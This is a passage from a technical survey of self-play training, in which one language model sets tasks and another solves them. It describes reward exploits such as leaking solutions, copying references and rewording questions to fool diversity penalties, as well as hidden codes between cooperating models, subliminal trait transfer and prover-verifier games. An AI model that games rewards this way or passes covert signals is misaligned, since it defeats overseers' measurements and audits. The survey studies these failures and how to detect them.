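so an increase from 0.4 to 0.7 is worth 0.5. The researchers also added two conditions, which another model judges. A tutor that makes a false statement or hands over the solution gets a penalty instead of the learning reward.

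They then removed each change in turn, using a four-billion-parameter tutor. The table omits the version without hidden messages because 40% of its conversations were cut short.

| Version | Learning gain | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 0.25 | 31% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| No penalties | 0.23 | 61% |

With no penalties, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, yet its learning gain was almost the same. The better test had stopped such conversations from getting extra reward, but it didn't give them less, and training doesn't remove a habit that doesn't lower the reward. Each version had only one run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gains were close enough that the reward could not have distinguished between these tutors.

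The same reasoning applies to a setter. Testing the solver on different problems, as Sundaram and colleagues did, removes the reward for memorised answers, but it doesn't remove useless questions that do no harm. To remove those, the designer needs a data gate or an explicit penalty.

Asking the student to work independently also fell to 0% of the trained tutor's moves. The researchers attribute this to the reward covering only one problem, while the benefits of independent work appear over several. A setter whose reward covers ten training steps could likewise neglect valuable practice that takes longer to show results.

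### Estimating improvement from gradients

Sundaram and colleagues need 16 training runs to calculate four rewards. *CompassPlay* describes a way to estimate each task's benefit separately, without training copies of the solver.

The estimate uses a model's loss on a correct solution, which is high when the model assigns that solution a low probability. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against the gradient of the loss. The method computes this gradient for the setter's task and for a small set of reference problems that represent the target. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the loss on the task should also lower it on the reference problems.

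Suppose a solver has only two parameters and its reference gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Four tasks with the same solve rate could still have very different gradients.

| Task | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 4) | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 |
| B | (12, 0) | 36 | 12 | 0.60 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | (−3, −4) | −25 | 5 | −1 |

For task A, the inner product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. A training step of size 0.001 on this task would lower the reference loss by about 0.001 × 24 = 0.024. Task C would leave the reference loss unchanged and task D would raise it.

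Task B has the largest inner product, but only because its gradient is long. A setter could exploit that by writing tasks with longer gradients. The method therefore rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is the inner product divided by both their lengths. Task A then gets the highest reward. In a test with one run of each version, the cosine ended 2.3 points ahead of the inner product on coding and 3.0 points ahead on mathematics. The inner product had been ahead on mathematics for most of the run, so a shorter test would have favoured it.

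The main experiment used Absolute Zero's programming tasks and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen code model. The reference was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the setter never saw. The table shows average accuracy as a percentage.

| Setter's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None (only the solver's role trained) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
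| Cosine | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

The last two rows average three runs, and the other trained row is a single run. The coding improvement over the difficulty reward is well outside the variation between runs. The larger improvement on mathematics is less certain because the cosine runs varied so much. The cosine runs also had the 32 worked solutions, which the difficulty runs lacked.

A full run with the cosine reward used 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward, because calculating the gradients takes time. After 40 GPU-hours of each, the cosine reward was behind on both coding and mathematics. After 69, it was ahead by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. With equal compute, its benefit is therefore small and appears only in longer runs.

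### Copying a visible reference

The researchers tried the same reward on Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems, but without any outside solutions. They showed the setter a theorem that the solver had already proved and used the gradient of that proof as the reference. The setter's best strategy was to return the same theorem, because a copy has almost the same proof and the cosine between the two gradients is close to 1. The solver didn't prove the copies on every attempt, so they still counted as suitably difficult. The copy rate therefore reached 96% by round 75, while a difficulty reward kept it below 1% from round 40.

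Sundaram and colleagues similarly found in early tests that the setter often copied sample questions from its prompt, so they stopped including them.

When the setter has to see the reference, the researchers multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J. J is the number of distinct tokens (words or symbols) that two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. A copy with a cosine of 0.98 and J = 0.9 scores 0.098, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and J = 0.3 scores 0.28.

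With this factor, the copy rate stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. But renaming a variable lowers J because it changes the tokens, even though the mathematics is the same. When the researchers made all names uniform at round 40, 4.5% of theorems were near-copies, compared with 1.5% by the original count. Both figures are low, but a longer run could teach the setter to rename more. Calculating J after making the names uniform would be a simple precaution.

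The combined reward matched the difficulty reward's final result with 40% fewer GPU-hours, but its lead in theorems proved was small, at 2,031 against 2,010 after 150 rounds. Both totals were growing slowly by then, so a small lead translates into a large saving in GPU-hours. Each method had only one run. The version that mostly copied was also ahead of the difficulty reward, by three theorems on average, so the setter's tasks may not have made much difference in this experiment.

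### A weak test of SOAR

The same researchers compared their method with SOAR, which they rebuilt because no public code was available. After 109 GPU-hours, their version of SOAR scored 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, worse than the untrained model.

They list five differences from the original.

- The inner loop used another reinforcement-learning rule, because their software made only one attempt at each problem.
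- Each inner training step used only one type of programming task.
- The improvement reward replaced the setter's whole reward, when it should have replaced only the part for difficulty.
- The setter received no update in rounds where a trained copy became the new solver.
- The new solver did not inherit the copy's optimiser state, the running averages that a training algorithm keeps.

The run also lasted only 20 outer rounds, while Sundaram and colleagues allowed up to 200. In the run they illustrate, the first improved solver was adopted at about round 27. The comparison shows that SOAR takes a lot of compute and is hard to reproduce, but it is poor evidence that rewarding measured improvement doesn't work.

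### Working from documents or human examples

A designer can also influence the setter by choosing what it reads. In *SPICE* (2025), one model plays both roles. As setter, it reads a document from a large collection and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. As solver, it must answer without the document. This gives the setter the same kind of advantage as in PasoDoble, and the answer doesn't depend on a vote. In an overview of *SPICE*, its researchers report gains of 8.9% on mathematics and 9.8% on general reasoning.

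Basing a question on a document guarantees a correct answer but not a useful question, because the setter's reward still depends on difficulty. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the formula for this reward is highest at s = 0.5. If a document mentions that a committee met on a Tuesday, the setter could ask whether the meeting was on a Tuesday or a Thursday. This is another coin-flip for the solver, so it would earn the setter the maximum reward.

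Yu and colleagues' own method, R-Few, adds human-written questions to R-Zero, the majority-vote method from the previous section. Each time the setter writes a question, it gets between zero and five of these, drawn from a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600 (1% or 5% of the WebInstruct collection). The next table gives average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3 model.

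| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| *SPICE* | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Training on the full human collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Yu and colleagues copied the *SPICE* scores from its paper instead of running the method themselves, so small differences between SPICE and R-Few mean little. R-Few consistently outperforms R-Zero, but the examples in the setter's prompt may not be the whole reason. R-Few also trains the solver on the human questions, with extra weight, and chooses its training questions differently. No experiment removes only the examples from the prompt.

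The questions themselves are better evidence that the examples help. R-Zero's questions became much longer during training, and Yu and colleagues conclude that this was the main reason they became harder. R-Few's questions also became harder but stayed about the same length. The choice of examples also gives the designer some control over what the solver learns. When Yu and colleagues used human questions from a single subject, the solver usually improved most in that subject.

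### Costs and remaining loopholes

The methods differ in what they require from the designer and in which loopholes a setter could still exploit. The last column is partly a prediction, since only some of these loopholes have appeared in experiments.

| Method | Main extra cost | What a setter could still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | The guide reads every task | Tidy but irrelevant theorems, and flaws missing from the guide's instructions |
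| Sundaram and colleagues | 16 short training runs for every 256 questions | Useless questions in a good set, and gains that don't last |
| *CompassPlay* | Gradients for every task, about a third more GPU time | Copies of a visible reference, and possibly tasks that resemble it only in style |
| *SPICE* | A large document collection | Facts that the solver can only guess |
| Yu and colleagues | Thousands of human-written questions | Questions on which the solver's answers are split for no useful reason |

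Sundaram and colleagues' full runs took between about 1,500 and 1,900 GPU-hours for a three-billion-parameter model. That much compute is hard to justify for routine training, but a designer could use their measurement as an occasional check on a reward that needs less compute. For example, the designer could train some copies of the solver on tasks the reward rates highly and others on randomly chosen tasks, then compare them on the target problems. If the highly rated tasks don't help more, the reward has probably stopped measuring anything useful.

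The designer should run this check on different target problems from those that determine the reward. SOAR had only 359 hard MATH problems for its rewards and used 64 of them in each round, so each problem came up about 36 times over 200 rounds. A setter could learn to prepare the solver for those particular problems. Sundaram and colleagues could rule this out as the main source of their gains only because they had kept the other half of the collection for testing.

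## Preventing repeated tasks and stalled training

Even when the rewards give the setter and solver a good equilibrium, training may never reach it. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which also train two models against each other. Their game has a good equilibrium in theory, but training often stalls, cycles or settles on a few repeated outputs. Setters that write problems for language models also repeat themselves, partly for different reasons.

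### A game with a known good equilibrium

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. A generator, G, turns random numbers z into artificial data, such as pictures of faces. A discriminator, D, looks at an example x and outputs the probability D(x) that it is real. The discriminator tries to maximise, and the generator to minimise, the quantity

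V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real examples and the second over generated ones.

If p_data(x) and p_G(x) are the probabilities of x among real and generated examples, the best discriminator for a given generator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)).

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator then does best by matching the real data exactly, at which point D is 1/2 everywhere and V is −log 4, or about −1.39. The proof assumes models of unlimited capacity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the usual conditions for convergence don't hold for neural networks.

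A generator resembles a setter because its reward depends on another model's response and changes as that model learns. For this reason, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, compares the generator's training to reinforcement learning. But a generator also receives the gradient of its reward, which shows how to make a picture more convincing, while a setter gets only a number for each finished task. GAN designers also mainly want a good generator, whereas self-play designers want a good solver.

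The comparison with GANs is weakest at the equilibrium. A GAN's discriminator sees real data, so it can learn to reject the output of a generator that makes only one kind of picture. When a setter is rewarded for a solve rate of 0.5, its problems are not compared with real data. It can write one kind of problem indefinitely and still earn the maximum reward, as in Wei and colleagues' long-multiplication example.

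### When the discriminator is too good

The generator improves by shifting its output in whatever direction raises D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture is real. Suppose the discriminator computes D from a score a, using D = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The slope of the generator's loss, log(1 − D), with respect to a is then −D. The slope has size 0.5 when D is 0.5 but only 0.001 when D is 0.001, so the generator learns most slowly when the discriminator is almost sure that its pictures are fake.

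To remedy this, Goodfellow and colleagues had the generator minimise −log D instead, which is now called the non-saturating loss. The slope becomes −(1 − D), which has size 0.999 when D is 0.001, and the equilibrium stays the same. However, the survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports that the new loss made training more likely to oscillate.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, found a problem that a different loss of this kind can't fix. Real and generated pictures each occupy a different tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. A discriminator can therefore separate them perfectly even when they look alike, and its gradient is then zero almost everywhere on both. Arjovsky and Bottou trained a generator until its pictures looked very good, froze it, and trained a discriminator from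 scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps.

With the best discriminator, V depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, whenever the distributions don't overlap, however close they are. Suppose every real example is the number 0 and every generated one is the number θ. Moving θ from 10 to 1 leaves the divergence at 0.69, but the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the generated examples would have to move to match the real ones, falls from 10 to 1. Wasserstein GANs train on an estimate of this distance, so the generator can learn which changes bring its output closer to the real data before the two overlap.

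A setter has a similar difficulty when all its tasks earn the same reward, as Alice's did once Bob had pulled ahead.

### Mode collapse

A mode is a cluster of similar examples, and mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only a few of the modes in the real data. Suppose half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, and the generator can draw both perfectly. The table shows how the best discriminator responds to three of the generator's strategies.

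| Generator draws | D for cats | D for dogs | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cats | 1/3 | 1 | −0.95 |
| Only dogs | 1 | 1/3 | −0.95 |
| Half of each | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1.39 |

The generator is trained to lower V, so it should draw half cats and half dogs. But ordinary training adjusts the generator as if the discriminator were fixed. When the generator draws only cats, the discriminator accepts every dog as real, and the generator's best response is to switch entirely to dogs. The discriminator adjusts, and the generator switches back. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* shows a generator doing this on a toy problem, producing one cluster of points at a time. Complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse, such as many pictures of the same dog from different angles, is common.

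Unrolling addresses this by calculating how the discriminator would change over its next few steps and adjusting the generator to account for those changes. In the example, the calculation would show D for dogs falling from 1 towards 1/3 after a switch. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that looking ahead ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced the number of missing modes. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) tested the method on pictures of three digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. Coverage improved with more steps of look-ahead, but reasonably large networks covered all 1,000 combinations without look-ahead, so network size evidently explained some of the collapse.

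Another fix lets the discriminator compare each example with the rest of its batch, so it can detect generated examples that are too alike. Self-play schemes that penalise similar questions in a batch use much the same idea.

### Circling the equilibrium

Two models can also keep undoing each other's progress. In the game f(x, y) = xy, one player chooses x to make f small and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = 0, y = 0. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new values are

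x − ηy and y + ηx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so every step takes the players further away. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.5, they move to (1, 0.5), (0.75, 1) and (0.25, 1.375), and their distance grows from 1 to 1.12, 1.25 and 1.40. Smaller steps only slow the growth. With η = 0.1, the distance still increases by 64% over 100 steps.

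When the players take turns, as many setters and solvers do, the distance no longer grows without limit in this game, but they still circle. Looking ahead works better. If the x-player assumes that y will take its next step, it minimises x(y + ηx) instead of xy. After six rounds with η = 0.5, the players are at a distance of 0.42, compared with 1.95 for ordinary simultaneous steps. This result doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks, whose games are far more complicated.

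### How well the repairs have lasted

These repairs made GANs more practical but didn't solve the underlying problem. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews years of work on mode collapse and still calls it the central concern with adversarial training. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) says GANs have often lagged behind other image generators at large scale, but presents an improved GAN as competitive at generating an image in a single step.

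Most of the repairs for GANs don't transfer directly to language models. A GAN's generator learns from gradients that pass back through the discriminator and the image, but gradients can't pass through a choice between whole words in the same way. Self-play researchers have instead tried to prevent repetition by changing the setter's reward or restricting the words it can use.

### Rewarding unfamiliar questions

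In *OpenSIR*, Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both setter and solver, starting from the single question "What is 1+1?". The setter's reward is a weighted sum that includes a difficulty score, a diversity score and the average length of the solver's answers. For the diversity score, another model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the distance from the new question's embedding to the nearest earlier one, so a question that repeats one from any previous round scores low.

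They tested the diversity reward on a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

| | Mathematics | General reasoning | Unique concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.58 | 14.31 | – |
| Without the diversity reward | 26.84 | 14.52 | 3,328 |
| With the diversity reward | 29.57 | 17.02 | 5,914 |

Removing the reward eliminated about two-thirds of the improvement in mathematics and nearly all of it in general reasoning. Kwan and colleagues ran each experiment three times but give no error bars for this comparison. The comparison is still among the clearest evidence that variety matters, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

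Because the scores are added together, a question with a difficulty score of zero can still earn some reward for being unusual and for drawing long answers. Nonsense is often unusual, so it can earn reward this way, but it did not take over in the experiment. In samples of 50 questions, the share that human reviewers considered valid rose from below half at the start to 94% after 200 steps. In one longer run, however, accuracy rose until step 300 and then levelled off, by which point the questions had become less varied again.

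### Questions that differ only on the surface

A setter can satisfy a diversity reward by changing the wording of a question and leaving the mathematics alone. It could ask how many chickens and rabbits share a given number of heads and legs, then ask the same about motorcycles and cars with a given number of wheels. R-Zero, the majority-vote scheme described earlier, is open to this because it compares questions using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. It groups similar questions in a batch and penalises each in proportion to its group's share of the batch. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) still uses this penalty.

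Suppose 40 of the 100 questions in a batch are versions of the same problem. If they form one group, each receives a penalty of 0.40. If the setter words them differently enough to form 20 groups of two, each penalty drops to 0.02, although the solver gets no more variety.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found this in R-Zero. They had GPT-5.6-Sol group 200 questions from the fifth round by their underlying task. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, and R-Zero's own method had split the largest type into 22 groups.

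*R-Diverse* documents the same failure over time. R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training, which made the questions look more varied, but other measures of repetition rose. When GPT-4o compared each new question with the three closest earlier ones, it labeled 71% of the new questions as duplicates at first and 84% later.

The method proposed in *R-Diverse* changes both what the setter's questions are compared with and how. A coding model translates each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, so the chickens and the motorcycles should produce similar programs. Another model turns the program into an embedding, and the software compares it with a store of embeddings from all earlier rounds. If m is the highest similarity to any stored question and a is the average similarity to all of them, the additional penalty is

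0.5 × max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, a − 0.25).

A question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35 loses 0.25, half of the 0.5 that a question of ideal difficulty earns.

With a four-billion-parameter model, average mathematics accuracy reached 52.6% after five rounds and was still rising, while R-Zero peaked at 49.1% and then fell to 42.9%. Accuracy was 49.6% without the store of earlier questions and the practice it supplied, and 50.5% with a return to word overlap. The store and the replacement for word overlap both seem to help, but GPT-4o still classified 53% of the later questions as duplicates. The approach also depends on turning questions into programs, which would be difficult for essays or advice.

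In a later comparison by Li and colleagues, which used the same base model for both methods, *R-Diverse* peaked at 49.8% and R-Zero at 49.1%, a gap of 0.7 points instead of 3.5. Their own method, R-Quest, uses a frozen copy of the base model to check whether a new question is the same type as any of eight others drawn from the batch. If it is, the setter gets no reward for difficulty. When a share p of the batch is the same type as the new question, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% for p = 0.1 and 6% for p = 0.3. R-Quest also trains the solver to reject invalid questions and penalises the setter for writing them.

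Over ten rounds, R-Quest rose to 51.9% while R-Zero fell to 34.6%. R-Quest collapsed late in training when the validity check was removed, but removing the repetition check caused only a mild decline and left it above the base model, so repetition was probably not the main cause of R-Zero's collapse. Repetition and invalid questions may still reinforce each other, because a repeated ambiguous question, like the coin-flip, can keep earning reward as the solver improves.

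### Blocking part of the vocabulary

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the setter can write and leaves the reward unchanged. The method blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the setter's vocabulary, except those needed for formatting. The blocked tokens change with each batch, so the setter can't rely on one fixed template. The researchers also tried making the setter's choices more random, but with too much randomness it could no longer fill a batch with valid questions.

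They added the method to R-Zero and ran each version three times. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Full vocabulary | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

More than four-fifths of the larger model's 4.4-point gain comes from three competition sets with only 30 or 40 questions each. On MATH-500, the larger model did slightly worse with 25% of the vocabulary blocked than with the full vocabulary. The smaller model lost accuracy at that setting, perhaps because it couldn't find good alternatives to so many missing words. Blocking also hurt performance when an eight-billion-parameter setter wrote tasks for a four-billion-parameter solver.

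Another test supports the claim that the questions themselves improved. Dineen and colleagues took questions from the final round of the larger model's runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5 mini confirmed, and trained a fresh four-billion-parameter model on them. It averaged 41.3% when trained on the restricted setter's questions and 38.2% when trained on the ordinary setter's.

A setter forced to use different words could just reword the same questions. Restricting the vocabulary raised the larger setter's Vendi score, a measure of variety, by 7.5 among well-posed questions but by only 2.8 among those with correct answers, so some of the extra variety was of little use. The restricted setter still produced 325 correctly answered questions of suitable difficulty, compared with 163 without the restriction.

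### Measurements that detect repetition

Any count of different questions depends on how the software measures similarity. Four versions of the chickens-and-rabbits problem with entirely different wording would have a Vendi score close to 4 if similarity is based on words, and 1 if it is based on the underlying task, because all four would count as identical. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* reports that its setter's problems were more varied than a comparison set, but it calculated the score from words and pairs of words, so the result is evidence of varied wording rather than varied mathematics.

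| What the software compares | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Words within a batch | Near-copies | Rewording, and questions from earlier rounds |
| Embeddings of all questions so far | Close repeats from any round | The same task in a new setting |
| Programs that solve the questions | The same method in a new setting | Tasks that are hard to express as code |
| Task types, grouped by another model | A few types taking over | Whatever the grouping model misjudges |

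The entropy of the setter's word choices is another warning sign. In Dineen and colleagues' ordinary runs, entropy and the Vendi score stopped changing after the second round. Word overlap and distance from earlier questions stayed flat throughout, so neither showed the change. Checking only at the end of training would be too late to prevent this kind of collapse.

An auditor should measure repetition with a different measure from the one in the setter's reward, since training can exploit that one. A practical method is to sample 200 questions in each round and group them by task. This made the problem obvious in R-Zero, where the share of questions in the five largest types rose from 17% to 69% in five rounds. With R-Quest, the share was 24% in the fifth round.

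A lower share isn't always better. When Li and colleagues compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, the share in round four fell from 30.0% to 16.8%, but the solver was less accurate throughout. They suggest that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver still needed to practise.

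## Private codes between cooperating models, and prover–verifier games

A set of tasks can pass every check for variety and still contain a hidden message. Suppose training rewards both the setter and the solver when the solver answers correctly, and the setter writes word problems in which the main character is named Anna when the answer is even and Omar when it is odd. A solver that learns the pattern can rule out half of its candidate answers without doing any mathematics, and a person reading the problems would notice nothing unusual.

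This is an informative equilibrium of the cheap-talk game described earlier, except that the designer never meant the names to carry information. Such codes can develop when two models share a reward and one has some freedom in what it passes to the other. The clearest demonstrations come from image translation and text classification, not from task-setting.

### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN trains one network to turn one kind of picture into another, and a second network to turn it back. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. As in a GAN, discriminators push the networks to produce realistic maps and photographs. Training also pushes them to reconstruct the original photograph from the map generated from it.

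An ordinary map leaves out roof colours and individual trees, so many different photographs fit the same map and the original cannot be recovered from it. Yet the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared, although the map showed plain grey there.

When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the maps, a faint, fine-grained pattern appeared in areas that had looked blank. The second network relied heavily on this pattern to reconstruct the photograph. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map damaged the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine detail.

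Chu and colleagues could make the second network produce any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to almost any map. The pattern they needed grew weaker as training went on, so the second network was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals while the first learned to write them. No part of the reward was specifically for hiding information. An invisible pattern preserved the details needed for the round trip without leaving visible traces of the photograph, which the discriminator penalised.

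An auditor can run a similar test on a setter's tasks by having another model reword them without changing the mathematics. If the solver's success rate falls much more than it does on reworded human problems, the original wording probably carried a signal. Rewording every task before the solver sees it would also disrupt the code, though a setter could move the signal to something that rewording preserves, such as the choice of numbers. For CycleGAN, Chu and colleagues instead suggest adding an image channel where the network can store the missing details openly.

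### Selectors that encode the label

In selective rationalization, a selector model picks a few words from a text, and a predictor model classifies the text from those words alone. The designer hopes the selected words will explain the classification. Both models score well when the predictor is right.

Suppose the texts are reviews, half of them positive, and the selector may pass on only one word or punctuation mark to the predictor. The selector judges the sentiment of a full review correctly 90% of the time. If it passes on the most telling word, such as "gross", the predictor is right 80% of the time. But the selector could pass on a comma for a positive review and a full stop for a negative one. Nearly every review contains both marks, so the code is almost always available, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. The code scores higher than the honest choice because a single mark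 conveys the selector's whole judgement.

The models can reach this code without planning it. The selector might by chance pick the comma in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones, and the full stop otherwise. A predictor that treats a comma as positive is then right 55% of the time, which makes the comma a slightly better choice for positive reviews. The selector then picks it more often for those reviews, and the predictor relies on it more. If chance had favoured the full stop, the code would have been reversed, as in the illustration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019).

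That paper tested selectors on beer reviews. One version first predicted the label from the full text and then used that prediction when choosing words, which makes a code easier to learn. The table gives percentages. The first two columns are for reviews that discuss several qualities of a beer, with the selector limited to about 10% of the words. The last column is for a second set of reviews about appearance alone.

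| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Selected words that match human marking | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.7 | 17.8 | 83.1 |
| Original method | 82.1 | 86.1 | 74.6 |
| With the predicted label | 87.1 | 68.4 | 85.8 |
| With the predicted label and a third player | 86.2 | 85.7 | 73.6 |

With the predicted label, accuracy came close to the 87.6% a classifier achieved on full texts, but the selected words became a worse explanation. For one negative review, the selector picked a full stop followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice. The last column is stronger evidence of a code, because a separate classifier did better on the words this selector left behind than on those left behind by random selection. The selector was therefore leaving out much of the real evidence.

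The third player predicts the label from only the remaining words, and training rewards the selector when that prediction is wrong. If the selector uses the punctuation code, "gross" stays among the remaining words, so the third player succeeds and the selector loses reward. Adding the third player largely repaired the explanations but lowered accuracy by about one point. However, it only discourages the selector from leaving evidence out, so a selector allowed to choose several words could in principle pass on both the evidence and a code.

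The equivalent test for a setter's tasks is to hide something the solver needs, such as the numbers in a word problem. If the solver still picks the right answer from four options much more than 25% of the time, it is getting information from somewhere else.

### Whether shared weights make codes likelier

Many self-play schemes use one model as both setter and solver. Two copies of the same model would probably find a private code more easily than two unrelated models, because they respond to the same features of a text. The closest large body of evidence is on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another's output even though the output contains no mention of it.

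*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment from Cloud and colleagues (2025). They prompt a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

In most later experiments, this worked better between similar models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students were trained on a million number sequences written by a Qwen model. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A teacher trained to count letters in words answered ordinary instructions, and other models were trained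 on those answers. Students that shared the teacher's base model improved at counting letters by up to 32.5 percentage points. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although direct training raised its score to 80.9%, which shows that it could learn the skill.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A prompt about cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and the student can fit the teacher's text better by shifting its own activity in the same way. These directions improved the fit most reliably on text from the model they came from.

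Shared weights are not strictly necessary, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), traits passed between models with different starting weights and different orders of training data. They also passed in both directions between models of 160 million and 410 million parameters. The effect may also depend on how researchers train the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect brittle in light of later studies, and the title of the LoRA paper attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

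These experiments are indirect evidence about setters and solvers. Their students imitate a teacher's text, whereas most solvers learn from their own attempts at a setter's tasks. A private code would also raise the models' reward, which a leaked preference for cats does not. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to self-play by training a model with GRPO on a judge's scores, though the judge doesn't write the questions. The judge's hidden trait passed to the model through the scores alone, even though the part of the scores that reflected the trait was ten to a hundred times smaller than the rest.

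Using models from different families is therefore a sensible precaution, especially when the solver imitates the setter's solutions. But it would not have prevented the private code in CycleGAN, which arose between two networks that did not start as copies of a trained model.

### Giving the two models partly opposed interests

A private code is useful only while both models gain from it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) changes the incentives so that the sender, called the prover, would often gain by abusing the code. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and is rewarded for being right. The prover sends it a message and gets more reward when the verifier says yes, whether or not that is correct.

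The prover and verifier cooperate when the true answer is yes and oppose each other when it is no. If a comma meant yes, the prover would send one even when the answer was no, and the verifier would learn to ignore it, so a message remains useful only if the verifier can check it.

Suppose half the pictures in a set contain a blue plus sign. The verifier can examine only one small patch of each picture, and the prover sends it a location. A verifier that checks the location is 99% confident in what it sees there, and one that ignores the message gives "yes" a probability of 50%. Each player's loss is the negative natural log of the probability that the verifier gives to that player's target answer. The table shows average losses, so lower is better.

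| | Prover points to the plus if there is one | Prover always points to an empty patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier checks the location** | verifier 0.01, prover 2.31 | verifier 2.31, prover 4.61 |
| **Verifier ignores the message** | verifier 0.69, prover 0.69 | verifier 0.69, prover 0.69 |

The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first.

- If they choose together, the top-left cell is a Nash equilibrium, but so is the bottom-right, which is a babbling equilibrium.
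- If the prover commits first, it compares the verifier's best responses. Pointing to the plus leads the verifier to check, for a prover loss of 2.31. Pointing to empty patches leads the verifier to ignore it, for a loss of only 0.69, so the prover chooses to be useless.
- If the verifier commits first, checking leads the prover to point to the plus, for a verifier loss of 0.01. Ignoring the message gives 0.69, so the verifier chooses to check.

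The result for a prover that moves first depends on the logarithm, which penalises the prover heavily when the verifier is confident that the answer is no. If the prover instead earned 1 for each yes, it would do equally well either way.

Anil and colleagues prove a general version and also vary when the players see the particular question, which gives eight possible orderings. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, "always say yes" may happen to be right, so the game can reach an equilibrium without a sound method of checking. If the verifier commits first and sees the question later, every equilibrium gives a method that accepts all true claims, given the right proofs, and no false ones. No other ordering guarantees this. In practice, having the verifier commit first means training it on many questions against a prover that adapts to it.

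The proof also assumes that the players reach an equilibrium exactly. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues trained the two players in alternation, because calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier took too much computation. They used a simple signalling task and a search for a coloured plus sign in a ten-by-ten grid. They then froze the verifier and either kept training the prover or optimised its messages directly.

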